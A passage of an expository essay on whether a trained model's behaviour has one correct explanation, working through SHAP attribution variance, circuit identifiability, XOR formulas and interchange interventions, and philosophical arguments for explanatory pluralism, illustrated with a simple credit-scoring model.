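# One Explanation or Many: The Debate over Explanatory Unicity in Explainable AI

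## What it would mean for a model's behaviour to have one explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model produces its outputs. A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs come close to the ones the developers want. For example, a bank's credit model takes an applicant's savings, loan amount and credit history and outputs a probability of default. A language model takes text and outputs probabilities for the next word.

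Anyone with full access to a model can read every parameter and repeat every multiplication. For a large model, this complete record is close to useless as an explanation because nobody can take it in. Explaining the model therefore means simplifying, and *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) concludes that an explanation people can understand will be only approximately correct. Researchers disagree about whether a given behaviour has one right simplification or several.

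Feature attribution is one of the two kinds of explanation that dominate the debate. It gives each input feature, such as a loan applicant's savings or the size of the loan, a number for its contribution to the output. Some attribution methods measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each input, and others mask parts of the input and observe how the output changes. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory that gives each player a share of a total equal to the average amount they add across all the orders in which the players could join. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attributions indicate which inputs matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model uses them.

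Circuits are an attempt to explain how a network produces a behaviour. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier ones and passes the result on, so one can draw the whole computation as a graph of nodes and connections. A circuit is a part of that graph said to be responsible for a behaviour. One common test is to remove everything outside the circuit, run what remains, and count how often its output differs from the full network's. A complete mechanistic explanation also includes what the parts of the circuit compute. In a network that recognises rectangles, some parts might detect edges, others right angles, and a last one might check that there are four right angles.

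### Where the two phrases come from

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used "explanatory unicity" for the idea that a phenomenon has only one explanation. They were writing about mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits. They knew of no paper on circuits that stated this assumption explicitly, but they found it implied when researchers wrote that they had discovered "the circuit" for a task. They also connected it with a general human preference for one coherent story and a definite conclusion.

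Unicity is the assumption that, for a given behaviour and a fixed standard of validity, exactly one explanation is correct. The standard must include the range of inputs over which the explanation should hold. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no single simplified explanation stays faithful to a model under every distribution of inputs. If the standard requires that, there may be no correct explanation. A standard is called identifiable if only one explanation can satisfy it. Similarly, statisticians call a model identifiable if data could, in principle, determine its parameters.

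The other phrase comes from research on how people use computers. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) draw on the philosopher Karen Barad, who holds that observer and observed take shape only through their relation. They complain that traditional work in explainable AI treats ambiguity and multiplicity as problems to solve in pursuit of a "singular, sanitised account of model behaviour". A sanitised explanation, then, is one with its ambiguity, uncertainty and disagreement removed. In the next sentence they cite Méloux and colleagues and say that mechanistic interpretability assumes explanatory unicity, as if the two complaints were the same.

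Unicity is a claim about correctness. It is separate from the demand for a clean, single account, which is about what to show a user. A person can consistently accept either and reject the other.

Someone who accepts unicity may believe that a credit decision has exactly one correct attribution, but also know that finding it exactly would take too much computation, so they have only a set of differing estimates. They should report how much those estimates vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain scan in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, recommends this approach. It treats explanations as quantities that researchers infer from limited evidence, and calls for confidence sets instead of single answers.

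The reverse combination appears in auditing. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, assumes that a behaviour need not have a unique explanation, but still holds that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors reach the same conclusion. Such agreement could rest on convention. If every analyst had to use the same method with the same settings, they would all produce the same explanation, much as accountants agree on a schedule for writing off a lorry, without anyone having to think those settings were uniquely correct.

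Whether an explanation is singular is also a separate question from whether it is sanitised. A single attribution with accurate error bars is singular but unsanitised, while three crisp heat maps shown side by side, with no mention of why they differ, are plural even though each is fully sanitised.

Explanatory pluralism is the view that a phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations, none of which replaces the others. This view is often compatible with unicity. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) argues for a strong pluralism because different explanatory goals call for different techniques, but this leaves open whether each goal has one best answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines pluralism with a limited form of unicity. It argues that no single explanation of a neural network is the correct one, but that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted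 forms of answer and the measure of error, finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem, sometimes with a unique solution.

The dispute is about incompatible explanations, which answer the same question about the same model using the same kind of simplification, but describe its workings differently. Méloux and colleagues count two cases, in which the explanations either name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

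### Four ways in which explanations multiply

Papers that report "many explanations" for a model's behaviour mean quite different things by it, and most of those things do unicity no harm.

Sometimes the explanations answer different questions. A rejected applicant may want to know which features counted most against her, or what she would have to change to be approved. The bank's engineer may want to know which internal components produced the score. Unicity concerns a fixed question, so it is compatible with different answers to these three. The question about what to change is slightly awkward, since *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* notes that one can always supply arbitrarily many different counterfactual examples for the same decision. A smaller loan might have succeeded, and so might a longer credit history. But both statements can be true of the model at once, and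 a question about the smallest sufficient change would usually have far fewer answers.

Analysts sometimes apply different methods or settings to the same question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose application a credit model rejects with high confidence. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run, with the same model and application, replaces all three with savings, checking account status and credit history.

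The cause is sampling. An exact Shapley value for one of d features requires a calculation over 2^(d−1) subsets of the other features, or 32,768 subsets for each of the 16 features in Alice's dataset. The method also has to determine what the model would output without a given feature, such as her savings, and it does so by filling in values from other applicants, here a random hundred. Two runs draw different hundreds, so their results differ by estimation error, as two polls of one electorate do. This error does not undermine unicity because, as Hwang and colleagues say, a fully specified rule for handling absent features yields a unique attribution.

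Some settings do more than add noise, though. Filling gaps from the whole body of applicants and filling them from a few typical profiles are different rules, so the two procedures estimate different quantities. Whoever picks the setting therefore also picks the standard for a correct attribution. Unicity still holds relative to each choice, but the model has no attribution independent of such a choice. I would guess that most users of these tools assume it does.

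 A user who sees one SHAP chart has little reason to suspect that there was a choice.

Rival mechanisms can pass the same test on one model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a nearly minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so it always equals X. The usual circuit test is to set everything outside the proposed circuit to 0 and check whether the output still matches. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both. A preference for small circuits rules out the last but leaves the other two tied. No general rule of simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

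In this example, the question, the model and the standard are all fixed, and there is no sampling noise. "The signal runs through A" and "the signal runs through B" both pass, so unicity fails for that standard, and repeating the same test would not change this. A different test can separate the explanations. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. A defender of unicity can therefore fairly reply that the original standard was too weak, but must then supply a stronger one, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the competing explanations.

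Finally, the explanations may belong to different models that are equally accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. In the model built from decision trees, prior convictions receive the largest attribution, at 38%. In the other, a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, age receives the largest, at 42%. Each attribution can be correct about its own model. Barez and colleagues note more generally that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

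This does not threaten the claim that a particular model's behaviour has one explanation. It does undermine the step from "this model relied on age" to "age is the reason", which treats the explanation as a description of the data or the defendant. It would threaten the claim directly if "behaviour" meant only the table of inputs and outputs, whatever produced it, because two models with the same table would then give one behaviour two explanations. Méloux and colleagues, however, ask about the behaviour of a specific trained network.

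In practice, these sources of variation combine. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that equally good models can differ noticeably in their attribution maps, and that the choice of explanation method adds further variation. Someone with two conflicting explanations has to work out which source produced the conflict before concluding anything about unicity.

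### Two formulas for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We can write it as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), meaning at least one input is true but not both, or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), meaning only the first is true or only the second is. With 1 for true and 0 for false, we can work through both formulas on all four input combinations.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) |
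|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same output for every input, so observing inputs and outputs can't show which one a network uses. Shapley values can't show it either, because they are calculated from inputs and outputs alone and are therefore the same for both formulas. Suppose an unknown input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that the average output is ½ when neither input is known. For the input a = 1, b = 0, learning either value alone leaves the average at ½, and learning the second raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, each input has a Shapley value of ¼.

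But the two formulas differ in more than wording, because networks built on them fail differently when damaged. If the unit that computes a AND b is silenced in the first network, the network computes plain OR and is wrong when both inputs are 1. If the unit that computes a AND NOT b is silenced in the second, the network is wrong when only a is 1. The two formulas are therefore incompatible, in the sense given above, as explanations of one network.

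Telling the two formulas apart requires changing values inside the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a procedure called the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter runs the network on one input, records an internal value, and then forces that value into a run on another input. Suppose the experimenter runs the network on (0, 0) and records the value of the unit that supposedly holds a AND b, which is 0. The experimenter then runs the network on (1, 1) and overwrites the same unit with that 0. If the network follows the first formula, a OR b is still 1 but a AND b is now 0, so the output changes from 0 to 1. If it follows the second, both intermediate values are 0 on both inputs, so swapping either one leaves the output at 0.

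That works neatly because each unit in the example holds one bit. Units in a trained network hold graded numbers, so someone has to decide which unit or group of units stands for each step, and which values count as 0 and which as 1. Because these choices are open, more than one formula can fit. Méloux and colleagues found small networks trained on XOR in which different formulas passed this kind of test perfectly.

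A network might also contain both computations and combine their results, like the network with two copies of its input. Each formula alone would then be an incomplete explanation, but a single longer explanation would cover both, so a believer in unicity can easily accept this case. It is much harder for them to accept a case where the same unit, with the same recorded values, counts as a OR b or as a AND NOT b depending on where we draw the line between true and false, and both readings are consistent with everything the rest of the circuit does.

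## The case for one definitive explanation

The argument for unicity starts from the full access that researchers can have to a network's parameters, which no biologist has to the molecules of a cell. It has four steps:

1. A trained network is a fixed object that researchers can inspect completely and alter at will.
2. There is therefore a fact about what it computes when it produces a given behaviour.
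3. An explanation of the behaviour is right to the extent that it matches this fact.
4. So when two explanations conflict, at least one of them is mistaken or incomplete.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) come close to defending all four. On the first, they point out that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it repeat perfectly, and researchers can intervene anywhere in the computation as precisely as they like. This holds for the model itself, but the product built around it may add random sampling of words, outside tools or further models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation of the model alone may not account for what the whole system does.

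Ayonrinde and Jaburi coin the term "ur-explanation" for the fact in the second step, meaning the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour over a range of inputs, in terms of the structures the model learned in training. They believe in it because of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory that keeps making accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. They apply this argument first to the network, reasoning that if it does well on inputs that weren't in its training data, its internal representations probably correspond to real things. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network, which probably matches the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the network's internal values, layer by layer and under intervention.

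The third step needs a measure of how well an explanation matches the model. Faithfulness often means only that the two give the same outputs, and both XOR formulas in the previous section pass that test for any network that computes XOR. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness more strictly, as the degree to which the intermediate values implied by the explanation match the model's own at each layer, so an explanation can get every output right and still be wrong.

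A dispute over attention illustrates the fourth step. Many language networks compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each word contributes to a weighted average used later in the computation. Researchers often displayed these weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a hostile film review in which the network gave heavy weight to the word "waste". Holding everything else fixed, they found other weights, concentrated on "was", that produced essentially the same score. They argued that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible" and that a heat map highlighting "waste" was therefore misleading. They treated the existence of a rival explanation as evidence against the original one.

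Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". They also objected that a trained part of the network had computed the weight on "waste", whereas Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand. A believer in unicity can accept this objection, because the altered weights describe a computation the network never performed.

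To make the comparison fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole new networks to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one new network scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, against 0.902 for the original. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the original weights but only 0.700 with the new ones, so the original weights carried information that the new ones lacked. The original and new networks are still different models, and each may have its own single correct explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that demanding a single explanation makes sense if the aim is to understand how the model as a whole turns inputs into outputs.

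### From one computation to one description

A network that performs one computation has one complete record of its operations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation", and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for a particular input. But a usable explanation has to simplify the record, and the argument so far doesn't show that there is only one right way to do that.

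Two equally accurate summaries of a fully known computation can contradict each other. Suppose a unit computes the average of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its value is 0 when both are 0, 1 when both are 1, and ½ when they differ. Suppose also that an explanation may describe the unit only as on or off. With the cut-off at ¼, the unit is on whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes a OR b. With the cut-off at ¾, it is on only when both are 1, so it computes a AND b. Both descriptions are exact when the inputs match and off by ½ when they differ.

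A realist has two good replies. The first is that both summaries are wrong, and the correct explanation is "the average of a and b". That works here, but a real network would need the same correction at thousands of units, which would bring the explanation closer to the full record. The second is that the unit's role depends on how the rest of the network uses its value. If the next unit responds only to values above ¾, the averaging unit works as an AND, whatever an analyst prefers. The second reply seems better to me, though it fails when later units respond to the graded value itself.

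Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and on what the interpreter wants to do with the explanation. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. These concessions don't contradict unicity, but they mean that the network alone doesn't determine the standard for judging explanations.

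Their case for uniqueness itself is thin. They say in a footnote that an appendix argues for it, but the appendix sets out the no-miracles reasoning and then states in a single sentence that ur-explanations are unique. That reasoning doesn't establish uniqueness, because predictive success may show that a theory is roughly true without showing that no incompatible theory would succeed equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention a standard example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. Explanatory faithfulness doesn't establish uniqueness either, since two explanations could match a network's internal values equally closely.

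The case for one definitive explanation still supports a presumption in its favor. Because there is a fact about what the model computed, anyone faced with two conflicting explanations should look for a mistake or an omission before concluding that both are correct.

### Who believes it

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues launched the search for circuits as a research programme with *Zoom In* (2020), a study of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called "deliberately speculative": networks consist of features, such as detectors for curves or floppy ears; weighted connections join features into circuits; and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They said that features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood".

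Their evidence for curve detectors, a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, shows what they meant by rigour. Images optimised to excite these neurons contained curves. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also read a method for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow that method, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that "curve detector" is a correct description, but an incompatible description might pass the same tests, and Olah and colleagues did not claim to have ruled that out. They acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many small weights. They were committed to explanations being falsifiable, which requires a fact to get right or wrong but doesn't require unicity.

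Their third claim, the universality hypothesis, is easy to confuse with unicity, but it concerns what different networks have in common, not how many correct explanations one network's behaviour has. Every vision network might contain curve detectors even if the wiring behind each detector had two incompatible explanations. Each network might also have exactly one explanation that resembled no other network's. Universality would still encourage a believer in unicity, because features that recur in separately trained networks look less like products of one analyst's choices.

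Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four networks of different design, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two features can be highly correlated but differ in kind, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies might. They thought circuits research would survive if universality were false, but would have to focus on a few important models instead of compiling something like a periodic table of visual features.

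Most of the evidence that researchers assume unicity comes from their wording. Méloux and colleagues quote six papers in an appendix. Cammarata and colleagues wrote of "the curve circuit". Wang and colleagues wrote that they set out to "discover the circuit" a language model uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence. Conmy and colleagues reported that their automated method "fully recovers the circuit" of a toy model. The word "the" proves little, since people say "the route to the station" even when there are several. "Discover" and "recover" are stronger evidence, because they imply that the circuit existed in that form before anyone looked. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the more practical argument that researchers who treat the circuit they found as the only one for a task may overlook equally valid circuits that different prompts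 or settings would have produced.

Narwaria (2021), in *Does Explainable Machine Learning Uncover the Black Box in Vision Applications?*, is much more open about wanting unique explanations. He gave two photographs of zebras to two image classifiers, and both recognised the zebras in each photograph with a probability above 0.9. He then used LIME, a feature-attribution method, to mark the two most important regions of each photograph. For one classifier, these regions covered the legs in the first photograph and the middle of the body in the second. For the other, they covered the legs and face in the first and the face and the middle of the body in the second. He calculated that one object could have m × n × p explanations with m images, n models and p explanation methods.

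Narwaria saw three possible faults behind this variety: a classifier that relies on inconsistent information, an explanation method that misses what the classifier uses, or two equally accurate classifiers that work differently. He argued that unique explanations would make models more reliable and might yield a "signature" for each kind of object that simple rules could apply. But each of his four heat maps explains a different combination of classifier and photograph, so all four could be correct. A classifier may also be more reliable if it uses whichever part of a zebra is clearly visible. Narwaria's wish for models that behave consistently is reasonable, but his examples don't show whether each combination has one correct explanation.

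Believers in unique attributions can also point to a mathematical theorem that singles out Shapley values, given certain axioms.

### The appeal of a single story

Psychologists call the desire for a definite conclusion the need for cognitive closure (Kruglanski, 1989, cited in Méloux et al.). Incompatible explanations leave that desire unsatisfied, no matter how well each one predicts.

They also cite two philosophers who tied explanation to unification. Friedman (1974) held that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must simply accept. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, accounts for several gas laws by treating gases as moving molecules. Kitcher (1981) held that explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of reasoning. Both accounts favour theories that cover many phenomena.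 Neither implies that a phenomenon has only one explanation, and two sets of arguments could unify the same body of knowledge equally well.

A preference for a single explanation is poor evidence that only one exists, because people who want closure would want it whether a network had one valid circuit or a thousand. The preference may also keep researchers from learning how many valid circuits there are, since a researcher who stops at the first circuit that passes the tests will report one in either case.

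Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the natural world contains regularities, that these carry over into training data, and that a network generalises by learning them. If so, preferring simple, unified explanations may lead researchers towards real structure in a network. That would be a reason to expect that a short explanation exists, but not that it is the only one.

### Practical reasons to want one answer

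Barez and colleagues describe the aims of mechanistic interpretability as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do. The right explanation matters a great deal for control, because an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour has to know which part of the network to change. In the earlier example of two nodes that each copy the input, an engineer who trusted the explanation naming only A would silence A and find the output unchanged. Olah and colleagues use such edits as a test of understanding, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do.

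Models are also harder to compare if each has many correct explanations. Suppose a bank retrains its credit model and gets a different explanation for the same applicant. If each model has only one correct explanation and the bank's method finds it, the change shows that the models work differently. But if each has many, the bank may just have picked a different one the second time.

People also want a single answer when they hold someone responsible. A lender that can choose among many acceptable explanations can pick the least embarrassing one, even if the law requires it to explain itself. An agreed method, like the accountants' schedule, would remove that choice. Debugging requires more than an agreed method, because a wrong edit will fail even if engineers agree on it.

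### One explanation up to equivalence

A believer in unicity can accept different wordings of the same explanation. For example, "a AND b" and "b AND a" are the same explanation, and Méloux and colleagues did not count a new interpretation when the only change was swapping the labels 0 and 1. This weaker position holds that all explanations that meet the standard belong to one equivalence class, meaning that they differ only in ways that don't matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues apply this idea to language models, where they found circuits with different connections that could replace one another.

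Whether there is one explanation then depends on which differences matter. If explanations are equivalent whenever they predict the same outputs, the two XOR formulas become one explanation, but only because the test leaves out how the network works. Under a stricter rule, explanations would be equivalent only if they predict the same result for every intervention in question. The XOR formulas would then stay separate, because they predict different effects from silencing a unit. Which differences matter also depends on the explanation's purpose. Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different parts of the network may be interchangeable for someone who only wants to know the algorithm, but not for someone about to edit the network.

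A further difficulty is that equivalence within a tolerance doesn't sort explanations into distinct classes. Suppose two explanations count as equivalent when their predictions differ on at most 1% of inputs. Explanation A may differ from B on 1% of inputs, and B from C on a different 1%, so that A and C differ on 2%. A is then equivalent to B, and B to C, but A is not equivalent to C. Anyone who defends a single definitive explanation by relying on approximate agreement therefore has to say where one class ends and the next begins.

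Defenders of single explanations can also answer the charge of sanitising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. They argue that a good explanation uses regularities to condense many observations, so that someone can reconstruct them or predict new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is compressed but explains nothing. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), takes the same view. On this account, explaining always involves leaving things out, so an omission is not in itself a flaw.

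That is a fair reason to leave out detail, but it doesn't justify hiding uncertainty. Brevity also doesn't settle which explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubted that one extra node was a good reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate.

### Do critics have a real opponent?

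Hardly anyone defends unicity in its strong form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert it, but they also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter. Jain and Wallace used exclusivity as a test, but allowed that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and thought the model should then highlight all of them. Morreale and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute unicity to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, at least if they mean a doctrine that its researchers would endorse.

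The criticism is fairer as a description of how researchers work. A researcher can reject unicity when asked and still run one search, call the result "the circuit" and never look for another. The researcher could show that they had not assumed uniqueness by publishing a second circuit that passes the same test, or by reporting a serious search that failed to find one.

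## The case for different explanations for different questions

A second explanation of a network's behaviour may answer a different question from the first. Philosophers of science argued about this idea long before anyone applied it to AI, and many now think a science can keep several accounts of the same thing indefinitely without having failed.

In *Scientific pluralism*, Kellert, Longino and Waters (2006) collected essays defending the view that some phenomena require several accounts, sometimes incompatible ones. They oppose monism, which they define as the view that a science ultimately aims at "a single, complete, and comprehensive account" of its part of the world (quoted in Ross's 2025 doctoral thesis on the debate). They are cautious pluralists who hold that nobody has a decisive argument for monism and that having many approaches isn't necessarily a deficiency.

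One argument for pluralism starts from the nature of representation. Any representation selects some aspects of a thing and leaves out the rest, since one that left out nothing would be a duplicate. A walker's map shows contours and a driver's map shows road numbers, and both are correct. A monist can accept this and add that someone could merge all the correct maps into one. Monists and pluralists really disagree about causes. A causal explanation treats some factors as irrelevant, and Kellert and colleagues think that two explanations which select different factors may be inconsistent with each other even though each works well alone.

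Longino defines monism as the claim that each natural process has "one (and only one) correct account", and that all these accounts can be part of a single comprehensive one. This claim is similar to unicity but stronger, because someone can accept that each question has one correct answer and still doubt that all the answers fit into a single account.

Pluralists disagree about why there are multiple accounts. Longino points to the complexity of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), Potochnik (2017) attributes lasting differences between approaches in biology to researchers' differing interests, which lead them to track different causal patterns. For AI, Longino's view suggests that a network small enough to understand completely would need fewer explanations, while Potochnik's suggests that even a tiny model will have several as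 soon as two people want different things from it.

### Why this rather than that

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known account of how explanations depend on interests. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), quoted in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, he calls explanation "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context". An explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and the context supplies the contrast.

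A simple credit model shows how much the contrast matters. Suppose the bank scores each application as 3 × savings + 2 × years of credit history − loan amount, with money in thousands of pounds, and approves those that score at least 6.

| | Savings | Credit history | Loan | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 | Refused |
| Neighbour | 4 | 3 | 10 | 8 | Approved |
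| Cousin | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 | Approved |

A bank's decision to refuse an applicant can have several true, compatible explanations, depending on whom she is compared with. Her smaller savings explain why the bank refused her but not her neighbour, since savings are the only difference between them. Her shorter credit history explains why it refused her but not her cousin. If the bank raised its cut-off from 2 to 6 this year, the new cut-off explains why it treated her differently from last year's applicants.

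Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, works through similar questions for a loan applicant whom a model has rejected. One is which approved application is closest to hers. The model would have approved her if she had saved another £1,334, borrowed £4,000 less or waited two years. The extra savings are the smaller sum, but to compare pounds with years, someone has to choose a measure of distance.

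Räz also warns that a contrast can hide what most needs explaining. Asking what the applicant should change takes the model for granted, when the better question may be why the bank uses this model. He therefore rejects the idea that every explanation needs a contrast. "Why was I refused?" is an open question, and for a model this simple, the formula and the cut-off answer it completely.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a serious objection to van Fraassen in 1987. They argued that if context settles which facts are relevant, some context could make any fact relevant, and any answer could count as an explanation. An astrologer, for example, might accept the applicant's star sign as the reason she was refused. Räz agrees that context can't make just any fact relevant. On this more moderate view, people choose the question, but the model still limits which answers are correct. If someone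 asks for the closest approved application, a correct answer has to draw on where the model actually divides approvals from refusals.

### Marr's levels

Explanations can also differ in their level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing information-processing systems, which Yao (2021) adapts to AI in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery that carries it out. The bank's model predicts who will repay (computational) by computing a weighted sum and comparing it with a cut-off (algorithmic), using the bank's processors (implementational). The bank could run the same formula on different computers, or use a different formula for the same task.

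Yao argues that nobody needs to follow electrons through a processor to explain what a program does. In the bank's case, each extra £1,000 of savings adds three points on any computer that runs the formula, and a record of the electrons in one machine would obscure that regularity. This counts against the assumption, which *In Defence of Explanatory Ecumenism* describes as natural and pervasive, that a more fine-grained explanation is better, other things being equal.

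In *Explanation and Understanding*, Potochnik makes the related argument that explanatory frameworks, the background that an explanation takes as given, are common in science because they improve explanations. The comparison with the neighbour takes the bank's formula as given, and it would answer that question less well if it began with the history of credit scoring.

However, Marr's levels don't reconcile every pair of explanations. The two XOR formulas agree at the computational level, since both compute XOR, but they conflict at the algorithmic level. Yao's adaptation makes such conflicts easy to miss because it describes a model's algorithmic level by its architecture, the general design chosen before training, and two networks with the same architecture can learn different procedures.

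### Four explanations of one refusal

Yao thinks Marr's levels leave out the social role that people give a model, and adds it as a further level. Yao then sorts explanations by whether they concern the model's mechanism or its social setting, and by whether they concern a particular case or a general pattern. The resulting four types differ in what they help someone change. Yao draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if manipulating X would change Y or its probability. On Yao's view, an explanation succeeds if it identifies something a person could change to get the effect they want.

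A diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output. It might show that the applicant's savings and credit history each added six points, while the size of the loan took away ten. An engineer can check this by raising the savings figure to £3,000 and seeing whether the score rises from 2 to 5. Yao puts Shapley values and heat maps in this group, but prefers to call such methods "AI Model Diagnostics" so that people don't give them too much authority. Yao compares them to an aeroplane's flight recorder. Crash investigators only start with the recorder's data, and also have to look at the pilots, the maintenance crew and the operating procedures.

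The applicant may get little from a list of points. An explication explanation aims to make the decision understandable to her, so the bank can change the wording, the interface or the choice of contrast. It might write to her that another £1,334 in savings would have secured the loan. To judge the letter, the bank could show her several new applications and ask which would succeed. But she could also understand a letter that was inaccurate, such as one in which the bank attributed the refusal to her postcode even though the formula never uses postcodes. Yao therefore wants an accurate diagnosis behind every explication.

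Suppose a consumer group asks whether saving more could ever hurt an applicant's chances. It wants an expectation explanation, which concerns how the model behaves in general. Here the answer is no, because the formula multiplies savings by a positive number. To show this for a large neural network, the bank would need either extensive tests or a design that guaranteed the pattern. Yao's example of such a design is the neural additive model, which adds the weighted outputs of several networks so that features don't interact in unexpected ways. This kind of explanation involves changing the architecture and the training data, and it succeeds if the pattern holds across a wide range of cases.

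A role explanation answers the question of why the bank lets a model decide on loans. It covers who authorised the model, who reviews its decisions and what happens when it goes wrong. The bank could act on it without changing the formula, for example by having a loan officer review every refusal that falls within five points of the cut-off. The test of success is whether the arrangement meets society's expectations of whoever grants loans. This is the vaguest of Yao's tests. Yao admits that such expectations usually go unstated and looks to the social sciences to work out what a good role explanation should contain.

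The types of explanation depend on one another, but none replaces the others. Yao gives the analogy of a wrong prescription. Knowing that the prescriber was a doctor tells us that they had the authority to write it, but not whether they misjudged the illness or relied on a faulty test.

In *Dimensions of explanation*, Hochstein gives a reason to doubt that types like these are separate. He argues that every scientific explanation has a communicative, a representational and an ontic dimension, meaning roughly that it informs someone, depicts something, and depends on what exists in the world. This view fits the loan case quite well, since diagnosis and explication look like two tests of the same letter, which has to be both true and comprehensible. A role explanation, though, still seems to have a different subject.

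### Does each question have one answer?

A believer in unicity can accept nearly all of this, because each question still has only one correct answer. The applicant's savings answer the question about her neighbour, and her credit history answers the question about her cousin. Räz also offers a way to combine the answers. A complete description of how a model turns inputs into outputs entails what it would have done with any other input. Anyone who has the bank's formula and cut-off can work out both comparisons, so they don't need the separate explanations.

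Pluralists can reply that this works only when people can grasp the complete description. Räz agrees that, for complicated models, people have to rely on approximations and particular cases. The formula also doesn't contain last year's cut-off or the bank's reasons for using a model. Nor does anything inside the model determine which question someone should ask, so "the explanation of the refusal" is incomplete, like "the distance to London" without a starting point. That is a good argument against how people talk about explanations, but it doesn't count against unicity, which assumes the question is fixed.

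Explication is harder to fit into the scheme of one answer per question. A letter about savings and a letter about the size of the loan might help the applicant equally, in which case testing her understanding would give no reason to choose one over the other. Strictly speaking, unicity fails for that standard, but the failure is harmless because both letters are true.

More radical pluralists hold that even a fixed question can have conflicting answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "problem of inconsistent models" in science, where researchers study one phenomenon with several idealised models whose assumptions contradict each other. It also reports Sandra Mitchell's distinction between competitive pluralism, in which rival explanations coexist until one wins, and compatible pluralism, in which the explanations are expected to fit together. In an abstract in the University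 of Pittsburgh's *Pluralism Abstracts*, Nina Atanasova calls pluralism about complementary models "trivially perspectival" and contrasts it with Longino's more aggressive pluralism.

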